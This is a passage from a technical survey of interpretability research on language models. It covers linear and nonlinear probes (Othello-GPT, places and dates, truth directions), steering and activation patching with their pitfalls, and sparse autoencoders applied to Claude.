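The accuracy in the first row is slightly lower than the 77% to 80% implied by Li and colleagues' error rates, but linear probes for colour do poorly in both papers.

One network can produce all three rows. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when $m \times p = 1$. If a layer stores $m$ and $p$ along two directions, a linear probe can read $m$ but not $m \times p$, as in the toy layer where only a product identified French. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. When Black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same concept, so a linear probe for colour would succeed if a researcher tested it only on those positions.

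So whether the encoding looks linear depends on the inputs and on which concept the researcher chooses. Nanda and colleagues compare this with a neuron that tracks the square of a distance. Such a neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. "Mine" and "yours" are also the more useful pair for this task, since the rules treat both colours alike.

The colour probes look even weaker against Garg's baseline, a classifier that was given the player who placed each disc but did not simulate flips. For colour, the baseline got 80% of squares right and Garg's linear probe got 74%. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline got 81% and the linear probe got 99%, so the model must have computed most of the flips.

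Both teams also changed Othello-GPT's activations to test whether the model uses the board that probes decode from them. Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one disc and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified it as the other colour. If the model uses this board, it should then predict the moves that are legal after the edit. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it left out as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

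Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding vectors. Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the vector for "empty" to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped", and subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

From about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, so its internal board does not explain everything it does. A simpler rule may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board in these late positions reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model may use more than one method at once.

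*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the board layout and that their board features were very similar. Othello is a favourable case, however, because the moves completely determine the board, and predicting legal moves requires knowing a good deal about it. Training on ordinary text rewards a model much less directly for representing any one concept.

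### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark used linear and nonlinear probes to look for facts about the world, rather than games, in the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested the locations of places in the world, the United States and New York City; the years in which historical figures died; the release dates of songs, films and books; and the dates of news headlines. The table gives the $R^2$ for the largest model, the floor that Garg later calculated from the spelling of the names, and the share of the range between that floor and the ceiling that the linear probe recovered. These shares are approximate because Garg set the ceiling to 1.

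| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Spelling alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 77% |
| US places | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 54% |

The nonlinear probes hardly improved on the linear ones, which is good evidence that the activations' information about places and dates is available in linear form. Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Asking the model for a place's location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

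The spelling of a place's name is surprisingly informative about its location. Some of the names include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and New York names often contain boroughs or numbers. The probes clearly found more than these clues for the world and the United States, but not clearly for New York. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on New York and suggested that large enough models might form maps of individual cities, but larger models might also just use clues in the names better.

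Gurnee and Tegmark raised another objection themselves. The model might have a direction for each country but no map of where the countries are. A probe could then multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. This would place every town at the centre of its country, which is accurate enough for a high score, but the geography would come entirely from the researchers' labels.

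To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed all the places in one country from the probe's training data, then had the probe predict their locations. The error for each place is the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned something like a map of its own, and concede that the model might instead combine regions of several sizes. When they removed whole boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to random guessing.

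### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether the Llama-2 models have a direction for truth. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" and "x is larger than y". They also wrote opposite statements by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller".

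They used patching to decide where to probe. In a prompt about whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, they replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The replacements that pushed the answer towards "true" were at the city name, at the end of the statement (including its punctuation), and at the end of the prompt. The probes therefore read the activations at the end of the statement.

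Marks and Tegmark mainly tested whether their probes worked on new kinds of statements. A probe for truth should, whereas a probe for an accidental feature of the training sentences should fail. This table shows how often their probes were right, along with Garg's baseline, which uses wording alone. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B model | 70B model |
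|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger" only | "Smaller" only | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two results are impressive because sentences comparing numbers and sentences translating Spanish have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false. The last two show how easily a probe can learn the wrong concept. A score of 7% is far worse than guessing, so the probe must have learned something whose relation to truth reverses between the two datasets. It could be "the first number is greater", which holds exactly when a sentence about "larger" is true and exactly when a sentence about "smaller" is false. The wording classifier made the same mistake even more consistently.

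Training a probe on statements together with their opposites prevents this, because no such stand-in predicts truth for both. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent truth more abstractly, and probes do generalise better in them on average. But probes trained on ordinary sentences about cities transferred to negated ones less well in the larger model than in the smaller one, so using a larger model doesn't make up for training the probe on one-sided data.

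The direction might instead represent how probable a text is, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Negated sentences help test this as well. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. In negated sentences about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability that the 70B model assigned was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets. So the truth probes detected more than probability. But the experiments can't show whether they detected truth or common belief, because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial. The probes were also tested only on isolated statements, and a truth direction can flip over a conversation.

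### Accurate probes that may only track wording

The same question about wording applies to studies of what a model represents about its user. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a Llama-2 chat model to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that a classifier using only the words of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The "users" were language models that researchers had asked to play people with particular attributes, so the conversations contained many clues to those attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show that the chat model represents its user, though it may still do so.

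Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, ran into the same difficulty with a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi compared 200 problems requiring mathematical reasoning with 200 questions requiring factual recall. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, matching a full probe with 1,024 weights. But a classifier based on word frequencies reached 96%, so the direction may represent a distinction between reasoning and recall, or little more than whether the text looks like a maths problem.

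Nabi then compared the model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. New probes still ranked the two groups perfectly, but the direction between the groups' averages had changed. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 across layers, or an angle of about 63 degrees. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so the new direction is clearly related to the old one but different. A claim that a model represents a concept along a certain direction may therefore stop being true when developers train the model further, even if the concept remains easy to decode.

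These newer models are small, open ones. Their results don't establish what probes would find in the strongest current models.

### Frequent and rare facts

In Gurnee and Tegmark's study, relatively obscure places in New York were the hardest for probes to locate. Probes did much better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, an older family of models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on more text, 2 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for Pythia.

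Merullo and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linear maps from subjects to objects worked for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues list the rare relations under "representation not found" rather than under any nonlinear shape. This is the right category because a failed linear map can mean either that the model stores the fact in another form or that it never learned the fact.

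This result also affects how far the other studies generalise. Gurnee and Tegmark left out places around the world whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models were very likely to understand. Both choices make sense, since a probe can't find knowledge that a model lacks. But they also favour frequent facts, where we would expect linear structure given Merullo and colleagues' result.

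### Why decoding cannot show use

When a probe predicts a concept better than the input's wording alone does, and still works on new kinds of sentences, it is good evidence that the model represents the concept, or something very close to it, by the layer being probed. As in the toy layer, the probe can't show that the model uses the representation, because it doesn't test what later layers do with it.

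Marks and Tegmark's experiments include a real case of this gap. They shifted the activations for statements about Spanish translations along different probes' directions, trying to make the model label false statements true and true ones false. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a genuinely true one, or the reverse. In the 13B model, a logistic regression probe trained on "larger" and "smaller" sentences classified the translations with over 95% accuracy, but shifting the activations along its direction had an effect of only 0.07 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones.

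A simpler probe, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, had larger effects than logistic regression. When both were trained on statements about cities, both with and without the word "not", the simpler probe had effects of 0.85 and 0.97, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate.

Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference to overlap between concepts. Suppose that truth changes an activation along (1, 0) and the topic changes it along (1, 1). A probe that ignores the topic must read along (1, −1), at right angles to (1, 1), and logistic regression tends towards this direction. But adding (1, −1) to an activation equals adding 2 × (1, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so it changes the topic as well as the truth. If true and false statements cover the same topics, the difference between their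 average activations lies along (1, 0), and adding it changes only the truth. These are the reading and writing vectors that Park and colleagues distinguished. The vector that detects a concept better can be less effective at changing it. In the 70B model, the two kinds of probe had more similar effects.

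## Changing concepts inside language models

Researchers change a model's activations and observe its output to test whether later layers rely on what a probe detects. Nanda and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT's internal board, and Schut and colleagues did it with chess puzzles. In language models, researchers mostly add a concept vector, remove a direction, or swap part of an activation between two inputs. These interventions test different things, and a concept can pass one test and fail another.

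### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering adds a vector $s$ to the activation $h$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for two texts that differ in the concept, such as a cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. If the output changes as expected, later layers respond to this direction, but the model may never produce activations along it without intervention.

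Removing a direction, also called ablation, subtracts the activation's projection onto a unit vector $v$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the model then loses an ability, the ability depended on something along $v$. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues combined this kind of removal with probing. They located a property with a linear probe, removed the probe's direction and measured how much worse the model performed. The result can mislead if the score along $v$ is never near zero in normal use. If the score usually lies between 5 and 9, setting it to zero is closer to giving the concept a strange value than to erasing it.

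For a swap, researchers run the model on a base text and a source text, and copy only the part of the source activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h_b' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In the toy layer with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a base activation of (2, −1) scores 0.4 and a source activation of (3, 1) scores 2.6. The swap adds $2.2v$ to the base, giving (3.32, 0.76), which has the source's score along $v$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the base text is a negative film review and the source text is a positive one, and the model classifies the negative review as positive after the swap, the direction seems to encode sentiment. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace by adjusting $P$ until the swap makes the model output the source's answer.

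### Sentiment, emotions and character traits

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used such interventions to argue that a single direction captures most of what several models represent about sentiment. Removing it while a model classified film reviews eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. A model that was right 90% of the time on a two-way choice would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas eliminated 36% of above-chance accuracy, nearly half of the total loss. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model apparently gathers the sentiment of the preceding words there and uses it later.

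Later work extended the method to character traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as differences between average activations for responses with and without a trait. An automated procedure can produce a persona vector from only a written description of the trait. Steering with the vector at a positive strength increases the trait, and a negative strength suppresses it. Projecting activations onto the vector can also reveal a change in the model's character. The textbook also reports a study that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them arithmetically to control several traits at once.

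Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary across emotionally neutral texts, because properties of a text unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores.

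The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as "format data into tables and spreadsheets", and calculated an Elo score for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower (−0.74). They also steered the model with each vector at the words describing half of the activities, using a strength of half the average length of an activation. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would be chosen about 77% of the time after the "blissful" shift and about 15% of the time after the "hostile" one.

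Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the relationship between the vector and the model's original preferences. This is better evidence than the two large effects alone, because if any disturbance of this size changed the choices, we would not expect the effects to follow the pattern in the unsteered model. It is less clear what the vectors changed. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words for formatting a table might make the model rank the activity lower, or it might make the model treat the activity as hostile.

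### From an effect to the model's own mechanism

Many different vectors can have the same effect. Suppose that later layers depend only on the first coordinate of an activation. Adding (1, 0) then changes the output exactly as adding (1, 5) does, although the two vectors are almost 80 degrees apart. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens in real models, where adding perpendicular components to a vector, or extracting it by a different method, made no distinguishable difference to how it steered the model. Successfully changing a concept with a vector therefore doesn't show that the model stores the concept along exactly that direction.

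Researchers also need to compare the effect with chance. For steering, they can add random vectors of the same length to see how much effect any change of that size has. For removal, a random direction is a weak control because, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, it accounts for an average of only 1/2,048 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. A stricter control removes a direction that belongs to an unrelated concept but along which the activations vary just as much. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that without controls of this kind, its interventions can't separate the effect of a particular moral concept from the effect of disturbing any stable direction. Its largest steering effects also occurred at strengths that pushed the activations outside their normal range.

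Activations outside the natural range are a problem because training never shaped how later layers should respond to them. Those layers may ignore the difference, or it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Even copying values from one natural activation into another can produce an activation outside the range. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that for most shapes of the natural range, swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside it.

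The software library *reward-lens* (2026) screens for this by measuring how far a changed activation lies from the average, relative to the normal spread. It flags an unusual activation if the intervention has at least 10% of the effect of the original difference between the inputs. A flag is only a warning, because intervening on a direction that the model really uses should also have a large effect.

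### The dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how a swap can succeed through a part of the network that plays no role in normal use. The paper's toy network copies its input $x$ into two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_3$, and always leaves a third, $h_2$, at zero. Its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which therefore equals $x$. $h_1$ contains the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output if it were ever nonzero.

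A base input of 0 gives the state (0, 0, 0), and a source input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1). Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the base state to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it would if the input had been 1. The direction is perfect by this measure, even though $h_3$, the only unit that normally carries the information to the output, is still 0. The swap works by turning a difference in the unused $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$, which is normally 0.

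To detect this, Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of the direction that later computation ignores and repeating the swap. In the toy network, this leaves only $h_2$, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect vanishes. A similar problem arose in a language model completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Swapping the activation along a learned direction in one MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but swapping the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%.

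Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful and that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. They have a point, because writing and reading vectors usually differ, so a useful direction between the two will contain small components that the output ignores or the input doesn't change. The question is then how much of the effect comes from combining them.

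*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures this by comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation, which requires no training. Suppose the source changes the activation by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping everything raises the output by 1. Swapping only along (0.92, 0.38), halfway between the change and the reading direction (1, 1), adds about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The partial swap has a larger effect because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in the source. The dormant pathway appears again if the output is only the second coordinate. Swapping everything then does nothing, but swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) still raises the output by 0.5.

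Training often selects directions of this kind. In 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with the usual objective of making the source's answer more probable. Just before the output, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole swap in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 across models. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole swap, the median error was 3%, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

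The problem also affects claims about where a model stores a concept. In one test on film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared each intervention's effect with that of replacing the entire input. Swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had about 10% of that effect, while changing it along the learned direction had 86%. A map based on learned directions would make this verb look far more important than it is.

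Tanyel and Ayvaz also re-examined a result from Tigges and colleagues, whose learned sentiment direction scored 109.8% in the Pythia-1.4b model. Since this swap covered every word position in a layer, swapping the whole activations would score exactly 100%. A re-run gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, so the excess over 100% in this model may be noise. In the smaller Pythia-410m, the re-run gave 199%, which is harder to attribute to noise. The sentiment direction clearly affects the output, but its score doesn't measure how much of the model's sentiment information the direction contains.

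An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, because the comparison can show that an effect is inflated but not what the direction represents. Makelov and colleagues judged one direction in the residual stream faithful to the model's computation, even though it reduced the preference for the correct name by 141%, compared with 124% for the whole swap.

### Why steering is unreliable

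A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs and that several vectors failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers. One set asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each set, Braun calculated a vector from 250 pairs of answers, added it at layer 13 and tested it on 500 new questions.

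On average, steering raised the odds of the intended answer, but it lowered them for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. Two geometric measures predicted which sets would be easy to steer.

One factor is how closely the pairs' differences align, measured by the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. If two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the steering vector is (2, 0), and the similarity is 0.89 for both. If the differences are (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), they mostly cancel, leaving a steering vector of (0.5, 0) and a similarity of 0.24. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable sets.

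The other measure is how cleanly the activations for the two answers separate along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score for each answer and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores. With averages of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a $d'$ of 1. In the second case the scores overlap a lot, so no single shift can move most of them from one group to the other.

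*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between separation and success across 50 behaviours. Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The 2025 study measured the size of the difference between positive and negative activations without accounting for their spread. In the example, that difference is 2 in both cases. It also scored how strongly generated text expressed a trait, rather than the odds of two fixed answers.

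Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction doesn't approximate the behaviour well. If so, a failure to steer a behaviour is weak evidence against a linear representation of it, because a set of questions may mix several behaviours that each have their own direction. Tan and colleagues also traced some of the variation in steering results to models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B", which have nothing to do with the behaviour.

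Better training examples don't seem to solve the problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none clearly outperformed the others. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet datasets that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others. Very different directions can evidently have much the same effect, as the work on non-identifiability would predict.

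Panickssery and colleagues, who developed the averaging method that Braun used, found that strong steering also made the model's writing worse. At moderate strengths, scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by only a couple of percentage points.

### Steering compared with prompting

Asking a model to write about a concept is easier than changing its activations. *AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods with prompting and other simple baselines. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), its results on Google's Gemma-2 models showed that differences between average activations were best at detecting concepts, but prompting controlled the output better than any method that changed activations. The benchmark also ranked sparse autoencoders below simple baselines, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform such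 baselines.

Prompting can control a model better than a steering vector even when the concept has a direction, because a prompt can change many directions in every layer and adapt the change to each word, whereas a steering vector usually makes the same change everywhere. But the result does count against treating good control as a sign of having found the model's own representation, since prompting gives better control without locating any representation.

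### Accurate probes that steer badly

A probe can detect a concept well but control it poorly when concepts overlap, as Marks and Tegmark's truth probes showed. The same can happen if the probe relies on parts of the activation that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to directions with a large influence on later computation. The restricted probes steered much better than ordinary probes and detected concepts almost as well, so the ordinary probes must have put considerable weight on directions with little influence.

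Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same gap in a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into components and compared the components that the probe weighted heavily with those that influenced the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing components that mattered to both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only components did change the probe's output, so part of what the probe detected had little effect on the model's answers.

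The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a probe for the difference between visual and textual processing worked throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening on the probe's direction had the largest effect at layer 5. The probe was perfectly accurate at that layer, but it was also accurate enough at other layers that researchers couldn't have identified layer 5 as the important one from probe accuracy alone. In another model, BAGEL, the probe worked in some layers but intervening along a single direction had no effect.

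Whether a model uses a concept vector can depend on the task, so a claim that it does should name the task. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) studied a direction for the category "moral" in 14 models. When a sentence ended with "is a matter of", adding this direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in every model. In prompts that asked for a judgment without a cue word, adding it lowered the model's evaluation of both moral and non-moral statements. The models could evidently use the direction to name the category, but steering did not show that they relied on it to judge moral cases in particular.

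Removing a concept and steering with it can also give different results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* describes medical tasks in which erasing linearly decodable information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but adding a fixed vector didn't correct the model's errors. The information seems to matter for the task, but the change needed to correct an error may vary from case to case, or the direction may also carry other information that the task needs.

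A stricter test compares steering with a real change in the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes such a test for models that control robots. Researchers change the input so that the concept takes a new value, and record what the model does. They then run the original input and shift its activation along the probe's direction until the probe's output matches the new value. If the model then acts as it did on the changed input, the shift has the same effect as changing the concept in the input. A vector for French would pass only if it made the model continue an English text as it would continue the French translation, which is much harder than making it produce a few French words.

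## Splitting activations into units with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can find only the concepts that a researcher has thought to label, and a steering experiment changes one concept at a time, so neither shows what the network's units are. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find those units from the activations alone. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

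### The objective and its assumptions

Researchers first collect a very large number of activation vectors from one layer. The autoencoder processes each vector $x$ in two steps. The encoder gives every dictionary entry $i$ a strength, which can't be negative:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$, a unit vector, by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector $b_0$:

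$$\hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions, weights and offsets to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

If the dictionary contains the French direction (0.6, 0.8) as well as the two axes, the autoencoder can write the toy layer's activation (3, 4) as 5 times the French direction, or as 3 times one axis plus 4 times the other. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours the French direction. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strongly concepts are present. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 4.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a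 penalty of 4.5, and their total of 4.75 is lower than the 5 for an exact reconstruction.

Because the decoder can only add directions, the method assumes that activations are sums of concept vectors. It returns a list of directions for any layer, even a layer that stores a concept in another way. In the toy layer that placed French sentences at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), no single entry can be active for both French points and inactive for both English points. The autoencoder would need a separate entry for each French point, and its output would not show that the two entries represent the same concept.

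The literature calls each dictionary entry a feature, whether or not anyone has shown that it carries a concept.

### From a small transformer to Claude

The idea is older than language models. Klindt and colleagues trace it through earlier work on word vectors, including a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues rewrote the vectors as sparse sums. The score on a test of whether people could make sense of the dimensions rose from 46% to 92%. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) later independently applied sparse autoencoders to transformers.

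Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train networks whose neurons each had one meaning, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons still mixed concepts, because giving a neuron two meanings can lower the loss that training minimises. Suppose that a layer has one on-off neuron, and that every text has exactly one of four equally common properties, each of which leads to a different next token. If the neuron fires for one property, the average loss is 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

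*Towards Monosemanticity* split the activations of an ordinary, already trained transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. It trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely. One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No neuron did anything similar, and the one that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

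They also checked whether the model uses the feature. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model write Arabic script after a list of numbers. These results are better evidence than the feature's activations alone, because the autoencoder's training included no information about the model's output.

The researchers chose the Arabic feature as an easy case because a program can recognise the script. To judge typical features, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Bricken and colleagues point out that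 a one-layer model is a favourable case for a linear method, because each feature affects the output almost linearly.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the smallest dictionary, 2% of entries were dead, meaning that they were active on none of 10 million sample tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live entries.

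The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the feature, Claude called itself the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a public demonstration in which amplifying the feature made the model's answers focus on the bridge.

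Two features for computer code are better evidence that a direction can represent an abstract concept. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero, and on invalid inputs to functions. It does not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised this feature's activation on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the correct version would have produced. The other feature fires on functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another one that adds. Raising its activation made Claude predict that code multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

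Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the dictionary wasn't just a list of the model's most interpretable neurons.

### What the label leaves out

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with what Templeton and colleagues report. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and monuments, and weak activations can easily outnumber strong ones. The Arabic feature showed a similar pattern, with 98% of tokens in Arabic script when it was strongly active but only 25% when it was barely active.

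Templeton and colleagues answer that strong activations have the most influence on the model. But under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation's strength should measure how much of the concept is present, even when the activation is weak. They suggest several explanations for the weak activations, including that strength reflects the model's confidence or similarity to the concept, that other features interfere, and that the autoencoder found a slightly wrong direction.

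*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of these experiments on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries with about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some, such as "ristretto" and "crema". Raising the feature's activation changed the model's answer to "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

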